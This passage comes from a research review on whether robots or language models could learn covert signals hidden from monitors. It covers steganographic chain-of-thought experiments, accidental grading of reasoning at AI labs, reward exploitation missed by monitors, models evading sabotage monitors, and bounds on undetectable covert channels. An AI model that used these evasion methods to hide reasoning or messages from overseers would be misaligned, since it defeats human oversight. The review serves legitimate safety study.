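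Mitri and colleagues then let the robots control their own lights. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably the light indicated where the food was. This measure rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell sharply until generation 46. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, although 11.2% lit up there more than half the time.

The information never disappeared completely, apparently because hiding it became less useful. Lighting up near the food puts a robot at a disadvantage only if others respond to the light. As the light became less informative, the robots became less attracted to it, so there was less selection against lighting up near the food. The evidence for this is somewhat mixed, since selection against lighting up was significantly stronger when attraction was stronger in only 11 of the 20 populations. But it suggests that when the penalty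 for being detected depends on outsiders responding to the signal, hiding the signal can weaken the penalty.

The robots' positions also limited how much they could hide. Mitri and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much lower mutation rate after generation 250. The robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but their light revealed just as much about where the food was, because more robots were at the food. A robot can switch off its light while it eats, but it loses points if it leaves the food to hide its position. Movements that a task requires may therefore be harder to conceal than a light that the task doesn't require.

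The robot had only partial control over even its lamp. Zubek and colleagues point out that what others see also depends on direction and on whether something is in the way. More importantly, the competing robots had no partner to inform. They evolved to give away less information, and sometimes to mislead, but not to send a message that only some robots could read.

### Teams that hide their leader

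Experiments with robot teams come closer to covert movement, but the researchers deliberately rewarded hiding. *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams* (Zheng, Panerati and colleagues, 2019) simulated nine flying robots, only one of which had the route. Each robot matched its neighbours' velocity and stayed near them without getting too close, so the flock followed the leader without any information about which robot it was. An adversary network used five seconds of all the robots' positions to predict which one was the leader. In flocks that the researchers had tuned by hand, it was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

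Zheng and colleagues then used evolutionary selection to adjust 15 numbers in the robots' controllers. For flocks that already flew well enough, they minimised

β · flocking loss + (1 − β) · privacy loss

The privacy loss was higher when the adversary was better at finding the leader. The weight β set how much flying well counted relative to hiding the leader, from 0 (only hiding) to 1 (only flying well). The adversary kept training as the flocks evolved. The final flocks flew well and made the leader harder to identify, though they tended to be slightly slower and less smooth. Leaders seemed harder to hide on routes made of straight lines.

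In *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Deka, Luo and colleagues (2021) let the robots learn how to follow as well. The team consisted of six simulated robots that could not send messages, and only the leader knew where the goal was. At each step, every robot earned 100 points per unit of distance it had moved towards the goal and lost one point if the adversary correctly identified the leader. One correct identification therefore reduced each robot's reward as much as losing 0.01 units of progress.

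Before Deka and colleagues added this penalty, the adversary identified the leader 99% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With the penalty, the team usually fooled the adversary and still reached the goal. In one example, a follower appeared to be leading while the real leader travelled behind it. Deka and colleagues say that the leader conveyed the direction through "hidden movement cues", but they did not measure which features of its movement the followers used.

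The followers did have an important advantage over the adversary, because their network processed the leader's position and velocity separately from those of the other robots, which identified the leader to them. In the flocks of Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, the followers treated all their neighbours alike and had no private information to help them interpret the leader's movements. The leader could steer the flock simply because the others stayed close.

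In both studies, the team hid which robot was leading, but anyone could see which way the team was going. In the pillar example, this would be like hiding which robot had seen the pallet while everyone could see B take the detour. Hiding the message itself would be harder if an outsider could work out the message from what the receiver did next.

Deka and colleagues also tested whether people could find the leader. For each way of controlling the team, about 30 people watched 50 videos each. They were less accurate and less confident with the team that had trained to hide its leader. When the researchers adapted Zheng and colleagues' method to their task, people found the leader more easily than in the team that had never trained to hide its leader. Fooling one adversary therefore doesn't guarantee that a team will fool another.

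The adversary could also have been stronger. Deka and colleagues describe training it on the first team's paths, then training a new team to fool it. An adversary trained on the new team's paths might have found the leader more often. Zheng and colleagues kept retraining their adversary and gave it every robot's exact position, but they tested the method only in simulation.

### How much was requested

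These cases differ in whether anyone told the agents to signal, and in whether the reward favoured signalling or hiding. At one extreme, *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which AI models are explicitly told to invent a language that their partner understands and an overseer doesn't. In the other cases, the behaviour depends more on training or selection.

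| Case | Told to signal? | Reward term for signalling? | Reward term for concealment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models asked to invent a private language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speaker, listener and adversary (Yu and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private flocking (Zheng and colleagues) | No, but the flocking rules were built in | No | Yes |
| Hidden leader (Deka and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
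| CycleGAN (Chu and colleagues) | No | Yes, through reconstruction | Not intended, but realism had that effect |
| Competing foragers (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues) | No | No | No |

Only the competing foragers hid information without a reward term for signalling or concealment, and they were not hiding a message to a partner. CycleGAN hid a message for its second network, but its training explicitly rewarded that network for recovering the original image. None of these cases shows robots developing a hidden movement code from a task reward alone.

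A combination of losses like CycleGAN's could still arise by accident in a warehouse. Engineers might want A to move smoothly and predictably, so they train a network to recognise normal driving and penalise A when its movements look unusual. If the robots' shared score also depends on what B learns from A, A could come to signal through small variations that the network overlooks.

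## What happened when language models were trained against monitors

Most of the evidence on what happens when a monitor's verdict affects the reward comes from language models. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use automated monitors to check that text for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers have deliberately trained models against such monitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally included models' reasoning in the text used to compute rewards.

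### Why penalising the reasoning can reward hiding

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far can affect the next token. The text can therefore serve as working memory. For example, a model multiplying two long numbers can write down intermediate results and use them later. The text also helps people oversee the model, because a model that is about to cheat on a task may write down its plan first.

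Developers who find such plans may be tempted to penalise them. The reward then has two parts:

reward = task reward − penalty for what the reasoning contains

Suppose a model can cheat on a programming task and always earn 1 point, while an honest attempt earns the point four times in ten. Without a penalty, cheating earns 1 point whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning, so concealment earns nothing extra. If a monitor deducts 0.8 points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, cheating openly earns 0.2 points, less than the 0.4 that honest work earns on average, but cheating without mentioning it still earns the full point.

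The penalty favours honesty only if the model cannot cheat well without writing about it. If leaving out the plan cut the success of cheating to 30%, honest work would earn more reward. The model also has to cheat without writing down its plan at least once before training can reinforce that behaviour. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that penalising the reasoning does not remove all misbehaviour and can teach a model to hide its intent.

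When suspicious text disappears but the behaviour continues, the model may have put its reasoning into a code, but it may also never have needed the text, or it may have learned to do the work internally while writing something else. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) therefore call a chain of thought steganographic only if the monitor fails to detect the reasoning and the reasoning is load-bearing, meaning that altering its particular tokens changes the result.

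### Replacing forbidden words

Skaf and colleagues trained a small language model, with about three billion parameters, to work out which side of a coin was up after a series of flips. The prompt gave the starting side and, for each flip, only whether the coin landed on the same side as before. The model earned a reward for the right answer and a penalty if its reasoning contained the words it would normally use for the two sides. The monitor was just a list of forbidden strings. No prompt asked the model to conceal anything.

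In the successful runs, the model replaced the forbidden words with other symbols and kept reasoning in the same way. It learned different symbols in different runs, much as separately trained pairs of robots would learn to use different sides of the pillar.

Skaf and colleagues then tested whether the trained model used its new symbols. They wrote the beginning of its reasoning, inserted one of the two symbols regardless of how the coin had landed, and let the model continue. Accuracy over 320 problems fell from 98% to 56% with one symbol and 55% with the other. It stayed at 98% when they wrote the same opening without a symbol, so the interruption alone did not lower accuracy. The inserted symbol was wrong in about half of the problems, so a model that relied on it completely would score about 50%. The scores with inserted symbols were close to that, which is strong evidence that the model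 used the symbols to reach its answers.

This test resembles the one with false directions for food-seeking robots, except that the coin model is both sender and receiver. It writes a coded symbol, then reads it back a few tokens later to use in its own computation.

In a second task, which involved multiplication, the monitor penalised a list of the usual ways of writing it. The model switched to another expression with much the same meaning. The researchers extended the list twice, the second time to around 70 entries, and each time the model found an equivalent that wasn't on it. By the definition given earlier, the reasoning was hidden from the word list, though a word list is about the weakest outsider one could choose. A person reading the text could probably have followed it.

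The third task required the model to reason about what the characters in a story knew, and the monitor penalised some of the characters' names. The model learned to encode those names, and this generalised to names that had not appeared in training. Skaf and colleagues worry that a model could learn to encode its reasoning from a harmless penalty, such as one meant to make the reasoning more pleasant to read, and later do the same for something more important.

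These experiments show that a task reward and a penalty can be enough to produce a code that the model relies on to do the task, but they don't show how often this happens. Not every run succeeded, and Skaf and colleagues report difficulty getting the coin result at all. They also chose tasks in which writing out the reasoning helped a great deal, so the model would have earned less task reward if it had stopped.

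### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

When a model swaps out a few words, its text still looks odd to a careful reader. To hide its reasoning from a better monitor, the model would have to write text that appears to be about something else. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) measured how hard this is to learn.

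They gave each model an ordinary request to answer and a separate calculation to carry out. The model had to update a running value step by step, rather like tracking the coin, and encode each value in its answer to the ordinary request. Another language model, the monitor, was shown the answer but not the calculation or the code, and rated how suspicious the answer looked from 1 to 10. The model being trained received a higher reward when a program could decode the right values from its answer, and a lower one when the monitor rated the answer as more suspicious.

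For comparison, Schulz and colleagues also trained models on each half of the problem separately. In one version, the prompt supplied the values and the model only had to hide them. In the other, the model did the calculation in a strange format and didn't have to make it look ordinary. The main reinforcement learning runs used a model with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and gave it the code in the prompt. A training step is one round of adjustments to those parameters.

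| What the model had to do | Values recorded correctly |
|---|---|
| Calculate in an unreadable but conspicuous format | Nearly all, almost immediately |
| Hide values supplied in the prompt | Nearly all, within about 100 steps |
| Calculate inside an ordinary answer | 69% after 760 steps |
| Calculate inside an answer full of arbitrary choices | 100% within about 20 steps |

The trained model's 69% is about what it would score by knowing the first two values in the calculation and guessing the other three. There were five steps with two possible values at each, so guessing them all would score 50%, and knowing the first two would raise that to 70%. The model got the first value right and was close to guessing from the third one on. Schulz and colleagues think it worked out the first few values internally and then wrote them down in hidden form. If so, it hid a message but did not take the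 further step of reading back each hidden value and using it to calculate the next.

They suspect that this gives the network too much to do while producing a single token, since it has to recover the last value, update it, encode the result and write a sensible answer to an unrelated question. Their experiments were not designed to test this explanation, but it fits the one clear exception, in which the ordinary request was to pack items of different weights into a limited space. The model could try several combinations before choosing the best, and it hardly mattered which ones it tried. It could therefore use those choices to carry the hidden values, without having to do two jobs at once.

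To test whether the models used their hidden values, Schulz and colleagues changed one of the values partway through. Past the first three or four positions, none of the successfully trained models returned to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, and the rest lost track. This is good evidence that the models relied on the hidden values, though the altered text was unlike anything they saw in training, which might explain some of the failures.

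The most relevant result for unrequested signals comes from a version of the packing task that rewarded only the final answer to the calculation. The 35-billion-parameter model learned nothing in the same amount of training. A model about ten times larger got every final answer right by step 30, and its hidden values also became accurate, although training did not reward them. It learned to use the code because the code helped it reach the right answer. But the researchers had told it what the code was, so it did not have to invent one.

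When Schulz and colleagues let a model design its own code, it quickly learned to hide values it was given, but its hidden calculations ended up only slightly better than guessing. The decoder in these runs was the same model in a new conversation, and it received a written description of the code. Two robots with no common language would have to work out a code without such a description.

Other ways of teaching the skill produced a similar order of difficulty. When the researchers trained six models to imitate correct examples, hidden calculation took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps to learn as hiding a supplied message, when a model learned it at all. Two of the six never learned it in the time available, and two others learned it with one combination of calculation and code but not with another. When the researchers only described the task and gave a few examples in the prompt, none of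 eight models could do a hidden calculation in an ordinary answer. On the packing task, GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models that could do this. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any working.

Schulz and colleagues say that nobody has yet seen a production model reason this way. They consider their results an upper limit on what models can learn, because they asked for the behaviour and rewarded it generously. However, they used their strongest training methods mostly on small and medium-sized models, and within each type of experiment the more capable model was the one that succeeded on the packing task. They advise monitors to pay particular attention to unimportant choices in ordinary work, such as how a model names variables in a program.

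### Companies that graded reasoning by accident

Developers can apply this kind of pressure without meaning to. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI had a policy against this, and discovered the mistake with a new automated system that searched past training runs. OpenAI found no clear decline in how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

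The graders were language models that scored transcripts, and in the affected runs the transcripts included the reasoning. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised.

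Letting a grader see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the same monitorability score. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to reasoning, in all but one case on more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties it looked at did not change much.

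Redwood Research's main reservation is that a weak effect on the grader could still add up in a very large training run. In its review's example, a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of its reasoning, and the grader marks it down only then. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it would penalize the model in 15 of every million attempts. The review gives the figure as 150, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Over a long enough run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same.

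The risk depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used, which the company treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer thinks the runs may be so large that even a tiny affected share would exceed the training in almost any published experiment. Correcting the error makes that argument ten times weaker, but without knowing the size of the runs, nobody outside the company can tell whether it still holds. The reviewer puts the chance that the accident led these models to suppress something concerning at perhaps 3%. In that case, developers would have lost a warning about the model's goals, though its reasoning would probably still reveal any attempt to do something harmful.

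Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that went unnoticed for a long time and exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. It affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought near the end of its training.

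The accidents show that a monitor's verdict can affect the reward without anyone deciding that it should, though none of this is evidence that a released model learned a code. A robotics company could make the same mistake if, say, it built an automated score for "good driving" from several measurements and forgot that one came from a security system.

### Reasoning that stops describing the behaviour

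Reasoning can also become uninformative when training puts no pressure on it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards based only on the final output. The rewards were misspecified, meaning they favoured something other than what the model was told to do. In one task, the model was told to keep its answer below a word limit but was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it was told to compare two responses fairly but earned more for preferring those written by Google's Gemini. In the third, it was told to write a program that passed all of its tests but was rewarded for programs that passed some and failed others.

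Yan and Hewitt trained one copy of each model with a misspecified reward and a second copy on the same prompts with the correct reward. The first copies did what the misspecified reward favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the second copies. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model exploited the reward. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about keeping its answer short and then write three times the permitted length.

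A model doesn't need to plan in writing to exceed a word limit, so the reward could change the answer directly and leave the reasoning as it was. Nothing in the experiment suggests a hidden code. Yan and Hewitt explain that the reasoning did not mention the incentive because the model tends to discuss whatever is in its prompt, and the incentive was not there.

Their remedy was therefore to have another language model read a selection of high-reward and low-reward outputs and guess what the reward favoured. They kept the guess that most helped an untrained model to score well and added it to the prompt during training, so no one had to know in advance how the reward was faulty. The models then discussed the real incentive in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

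A monitor's failure is therefore poor evidence of hiding, whether the monitor reads text or watches movement. Suppose a warehouse robot records its intended route in a log, and training rewards only the deliveries. The log could stop matching the route because training never rewarded an accurate log. To show that the log or the movement contained a code, someone would still have to find a receiver that used it.

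### How far models can control their reasoning

Even a model with an incentive to disguise its reasoning may be unable to do so. Researchers measure how well a model can control its reasoning by giving it an ordinary problem and an instruction about how to reason, such as to use only lowercase letters. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues give the example of solving a genetics problem without writing "chromosome" in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*. Controllability is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

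Until recently the scores were low. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in March 2026 that 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Chen and colleagues found that models were much better at following similar instructions about their final answers. Controllability also fell as models reasoned for longer and as they went through more reinforcement learning. In one small open model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

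Six months later, a new model fit neither pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens), because longer ones are harder to control. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. When asked, Astra could also fill its reasoning with unrelated imagery and still answer the question correctly.

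Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas in the earlier study reinforcement learning had lowered controllability. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, but is fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning. As controllability rose, the model also got better at working without writing any reasoning. This might explain part of the rise, because a model that can solve a problem internally is free to write whatever it is told to.

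Astra's reasoning also gives monitors less evidence than its predecessor's did, mostly because its chains of thought are shorter and leave that evidence out. Some are empty or nearly empty. Financial Express, in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained actions but no reasoning text. A monitor with access to both the actions and the reasoning did much better. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, the model almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that had access to everything Astra did.

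Leaving out reasoning is different from encoding it, and the evidence still points against encoding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary, unrelated text. When a task required written reasoning, the model did not seem able to hide it. According to an OpenAI summary quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the more recent GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. That could again mean that the model leaves reasoning out rather than encoding it.

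Anthropic looked for a code more directly in Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its *System Card* (2026). It retrained a model on the original reasoning and, separately, on a paraphrased version. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning but changes the wording, so it should destroy a code that depends on particular words. *Section 4b*, a summary of the card published by hugobowne, gives a score of about 0.864 on mathematics problems with either version, and 0.163 with the reasoning left empty. The reasoning clearly helped, and paraphrasing it removed almost none of the benefit. The test could still have missed a rare code unrelated to mathematics.

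Agents can also develop covert channels while they work, without further training. In an experiment in *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models did so even though the sender had instructions to keep the information confidential.

### What carries over from text to movement

The incentive carries over most directly from language models to robots. A network that penalises unusual driving would affect robot A's score the way a word list affects a language model's, whether the code is made of words or wheel movements.

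Arbitrary choices should matter for robots too. The packing task made hiding easy because the model could try one combination or another without affecting its answer, and A can likewise choose either side of the pillar when both take equally long. The robots' problem is easier in one respect, because A already knows whether a pallet is blocking the aisle and only has to communicate that. This is closer to hiding a supplied message than to hiding a calculation, so the difficulty language models have with hidden calculations is not much reassurance about robots.

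Inventing the code is likely to be harder for robots, though. The models that Skaf and colleagues trained had already learned from huge amounts of text that many symbols can stand for the same thing. When the monitor ruled out one expression, the model could use others, some of which worked straight away. A robot that starts with random habits has no such alternatives and has to build its code from an accidental link between what it sees and how it moves.

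Language models also have the advantage that tokens contain no noise, so a model reads back exactly what it wrote, however many steps the calculation takes. If it misread one value in ten while tracking something with two possible values, such as the coin, its final value after nine steps would be right only (1 + 0.8⁹)/2, or about 57%, of the time, hardly better than guessing. A robot that misread a single left-or-right signal at the same rate would still be right 90% of the time. Noise in wheels and sensors would therefore damage a long calculation spread over many movements much more than a short message.

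A language model writes and reads its chain of thought with the same parameters, so it has the advantage that Mordatch and Abbeel's agents gained from sharing one network. Robots with separate policies lack that advantage. Even if every robot in a fleet runs a copy of one policy, what one robot sees of another's movement differs from the commands that produced it.

The monitors in these experiments received the visible text exactly as the model wrote it, so the model could hide something only by making it hard to interpret. A robot may also be able to hide a signal in movements that the monitor's sensors don't reliably detect, like the lean that B could read but the ceiling camera mostly missed.

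## How much a robot's recorded movement can carry, and who could read it

Motors, floors and cameras distort a movement between robot A's command and someone else's recording, which limits how much information a code can carry and who could read it. A movement too small for a monitor's camera to detect can work as a signal only if the receiver can still detect it. Whether training would produce such a code is a separate question, which depends on whether A's score improves when a particular receiver understands it.

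### From command to recording

A policy may issue 50 new wheel speeds a second, but the wheels can't follow each one immediately, because the robot has mass and its motors have limited force. Suppose that after a sudden change of command, the robot makes up about 63% of the difference in a time τ, then 63% of what remains in the next τ, and so on. If the commanded speed wobbles f times a second, the robot's actual wobble is only this fraction of the commanded one:

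1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²)

With τ at 0.2 seconds, a wobble that takes five seconds per cycle keeps 97% of its amplitude. A wobble at one cycle per second keeps 62%, and one at five cycles per second keeps 16%, so most of the fast variation is lost before a camera could record it.

A robot's task disturbs whatever movement is left to carry a signal. Chang and colleagues deliberately built messages into robots' movements. In one of their simulations, a controller landing a rocket kept correcting the fluctuations that carried the message. In another, an opposing football team collided with the players whose movements carried it.

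The camera adds further limits. A speed wobble of 0.1 metres per second shifts a robot's body by about 16 millimetres either way at one cycle a second, but by only 3 millimetres at five. If a ceiling camera spreads 1,920 pixels over ten metres of floor, each pixel covers about 5 millimetres, so the slower wobble should be visible but the faster one may not be. At 30 frames a second, the camera also makes any wobble faster than 15 cycles a second look slower than it is. A command that alternates at every step of a 50-step-a-second policy completes 25 cycles a second, but in the footage it would look like five cycles a second. The frames also don't line up with the policy's steps, and the camera's clock and the policy's clock may run at slightly different speeds.

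A partner robot's camera has the same kinds of limits. A code that develops in a simulator without these distortions may therefore fail on real machines, much as a little noise destroyed the patterns that CycleGAN hid in maps.

### A code built for the purpose

Chang and colleagues designed their code around these obstacles. It uses the small random variations that many learned policies already produce, or that engineers can add. A secret key generates a different noise pattern for each symbol in an alphabet, and the robot's movement includes the pattern for the symbol it is sending. An auditor with the key regenerates all the patterns, compares each with the recorded movement and picks the best match.

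The software compares the movement with the pattern one frequency at a time. A sluggish body shrinks and delays each frequency by a roughly fixed amount, which does not change how consistently the movement follows the pattern at that frequency. If R is the pattern's power divided by the power of everything else at that frequency, the strength of the match is R/(R + 1). This is 0.5 when the two powers are equal, but only 0.09 when the pattern has a tenth of the power of everything else. A weak match can still stand out if the recording is long enough for chance resemblances to average out. To deal with the clocks, the software tries 101 policy speeds, up to 20% slower or faster than the nominal one.

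The table gives message times at which the auditor decoded every test message correctly.

| Setting | Message | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot driving to goals | 3 bits | 10.8 s | 0.28 |
| Simulated rocket lander | 3 bits | 5.8 s | 0.52 |
| Simulated arm with two joints | 3 bits | 5.5 s | 0.54 |
| Three simulated footballers with opponents | 6 bits | 51.6 s | 0.12 |
| Four real wheeled robots, together | 8 bits | 10 s | 0.80 |

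Each real robot contributed two bits in ten seconds, or 0.2 bits a second. The auditor read the simulated robots' messages from video but followed the real robots with motion capture, which tracks positions much more precisely than a typical security camera, so the real-robot result doesn't show what someone could recover from warehouse footage.

Shorter recordings led to more mistakes. With six seconds instead of ten, the auditor got the whole eight-bit message right in 95% of runs, and with four seconds in 65%. Chang and colleagues use a standard formula for how much a symbol conveys when the decoder is sometimes wrong:

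C = log₂ M − H₂(a) − (1 − a) log₂(M − 1)

M is the number of symbols, and a is the share the auditor decodes correctly. H₂(a) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a symbol was decoded correctly, and the last term is the uncertainty about which symbol the robot sent when the decoding is wrong. With M = 4 and a = 0.9, C = 2 − 0.469 − 0.158, or about 1.37 bits per symbol instead of two. If the auditor only guesses, so that a = 0.25, C is zero.

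By this formula, the real robots could have sent information faster. With four-second recordings, the auditor decoded 88.8% of symbols correctly, which gives 1.32 bits per symbol, or 0.33 bits a second for each robot. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong symbols, and that the message is very long, with enough redundancy to correct them. The rate therefore doesn't apply to a robot with one urgent fact to convey.

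Engineers also gave this code features that ordinary training would not provide, such as a shared key and an agreed start time for each symbol. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that someone with recordings of the robot's ordinary movement might still notice extra variation in one band of frequencies, without being able to read the message.

The task limits how strong such a signal can be, and sometimes the task fails while the message can still be decoded. In the lander simulation, Chang and colleagues added random noise slightly weaker than the message itself. The auditor still read every message, but successful landings fell from 79.2% to 6.8%. In football, noise lowered the scoring rate from 1.00 to 0.88 when it carried no message and to 0.90 when it did, so the drop came from the unsteadiness and not from the message.

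These rates are a benchmark for codes in small variations, but other kinds of movement may exceed them. At the pillar, A conveys one bit in a single pass by choosing a side. A code running at 0.2 bits a second would take five seconds to convey that bit.

### Messages in ordinary choices

Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, showed how much a robot's visible choices could carry if a designer used them well. A sender receives a message that has nothing to do with its task. It then performs the task, and a receiver tries to work out the message from its actions. Their joint score is the average of

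task reward + ζ · (1 if the receiver guesses correctly, 0 if not)

where ζ sets how much communication matters. The method first trains a policy that does the task well but leaves as much as possible to chance. The message then settles the choices that chance would otherwise have settled. Averaged over all messages, every action keeps its original probability, so the average task reward stays the same. The receiver has a copy of the policy and works back from the actions to the message.

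The sender can convey more information if its policy was less predictable to begin with. If A passes the pillar on the left half the time and on the right half the time, its choice can carry one bit. If A goes left nine times in ten, the choice can carry at most 0.47 bits, and if A always goes left, it carries nothing.

Keeping the usual frequencies can also remove most of the capacity to signal. Suppose a pallet blocks the aisle on one trip in ten, and A has to keep going left on half of all trips. A could go left on every blocked trip and on four in nine clear trips, but B would then learn only 0.11 bits per trip about whether the aisle was blocked, compared with 0.47 if A went left only on blocked trips. Anyone with a log of the pallets could still see that A never went right when the aisle was blocked.

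Sokota and colleagues sent black-and-white pictures through two simulated tasks, using 256-pixel pictures for balancing a pole on a cart and 484-pixel pictures for the video game Pong. With suitable settings, every pixel arrived correctly and the sender still achieved the highest possible task score. A follow-up, *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024), used messages drawn from a language model and policies that had earned perfect scores in all 100 games.

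These messages were much longer than eight bits partly because the receiver saw every action exactly. When the simulation replaced 5% of the actions with random ones, the pictures sent by the cart were still hard to distinguish from the originals. In Pong, the receiver could still read the message, but the sender won only about 80% of its games.

How much information a robot's movements can carry is a poor guide to how much training will lead it to send. In a test on a four-by-four grid, Sokota and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a sender whose task explicitly included communication, then paired it with a receiver that always made the best possible guess. The pair did well with 8 or 32 possible messages, but with 128 the guess was right only slightly more than half the time, while the designed method remained nearly perfect. One reason may be that an action's meaning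 depends on what the sender would have done with a different message, and ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action mainly by what follows it.

Stopping places are another kind of choice. Shao derives bounds on how many positions an agent can use as symbols when a radio base station has to tell them apart. One bound comes from geometry. If any two positions must be at least a distance d apart, circles of diameter d around them can't overlap, so only a limited number fit. For a rectangle with sides a and b, the number J satisfies

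J ≤ [ab + (a + b)d + πd²/4] / (πd²/4)

Suppose A can stop anywhere in a bay two metres square, and B can distinguish two positions only if they are at least half a metre apart. The bay then holds at most 31 distinguishable positions, so one stop carries less than five bits. Halving the required distance raises the limit to 102, which adds less than two bits.

B could also watch for longer. In Shao's model, the chance of confusing two positions falls exponentially with the number of measurements, so positions can be closer together. But each symbol then takes longer, and beyond some point the extra time reduces the rate of communication. Shao assumes that the agent places its object perfectly. A robot that stops a few centimetres off target would need wider spacing, and a bay where it has to unload at an exact spot would leave hardly any choice of position.

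### How much could go unnoticed

These figures don't account for whether an outsider would notice the signal. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) worked out how much a sender can convey without a watcher detecting any message. AWGN stands for additive white Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and is independent from one moment to the next. Over n uses of such a channel, the sender can convey a number of bits proportional to √n without being detected, so a hundred times as many movements carry only ten times as much.

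The reason is that the watcher's evidence builds up, so a sender who transmits more often has to make each signal weaker. Let P be the signal's average power and σ² the power of the noise, which for simplicity is the same for the receiver and the watcher. A watcher who only guesses has a false-alarm rate and a missed-detection rate that add up to 1. Bash and colleagues show that, when the signal is weak enough, even the best test can lower that sum by at most

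P√n / (2√2 σ²)

To keep this at some small value ε, the sender sets P = 2√2 εσ²/√n. The receiver gets about P/(2σ² ln 2) bits from each use of such a weak signal, so n uses convey roughly

nP/(2σ² ln 2) ≈ 2.04 ε√n bits

If ε is 0.1 and half the recordings contain a signal, a watcher judging which ones do would be right at most 55% of the time. In 10,000 movements, which take 200 seconds at 50 a second, the sender could convey about 20 bits using a signal with less than 0.3% of the noise's power. In a million movements, which take about five and a half hours, it could convey about 204 bits. At 0.2 bits a second, the rate of one of Chang and colleagues' real robots, it would convey 40 bits in the shorter period and 4,000 in the longer one.

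The result depends on the assumptions that both the receiver and the watcher have a noisy view, that the sender knows a minimum level for the watcher's noise, and that the sender and receiver share a secret codebook they use for only one message. According to *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015), hiding is impossible if the watcher's view has no noise, but there is no limit to what the sender can convey if the watcher's view is noisy and the receiver's isn't.

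According to *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), the sender doesn't need to share a secret with the receiver if the receiver's view is better than the watcher's, as when B reads a slight lean that the ceiling camera mostly misses. The paper also cites an exception to the square-root law. If the sender and receiver share enough secret material, they can hide information at a steady rate in the timing of items passing through a queue.

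Real robots' jitter usually isn't independent from one moment to the next. *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023) shows that the square-root law still holds for Gaussian noise that is correlated over time, and for some kinds of non-Gaussian noise.

In the law's proof, the watcher knows exactly what the noise looks like when nobody is sending. A real warehouse inspector seldom knows so precisely how a robot moves when it isn't signalling, so robots might be able to send more undetected than the law allows. But jointly trained robots would use the same signalling habit on every trip instead of a fresh codebook, and the repetition would help an outsider learn it.

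### A partner in view, or the robot's own later self

Training most clearly rewards signals to a partner that can see the robot, because under a shared reward the time B saves also raises A's score. But B has to decide quickly. Waiting five seconds to read one bit from A's jitter would use up half of the ten seconds that a perfect code saves per trip. B can read A's choice of which side of the pillar to pass at once. Slower codes are better for facts that change slowly, such as A's battery level, and for robots that work near each other for minutes at a time.

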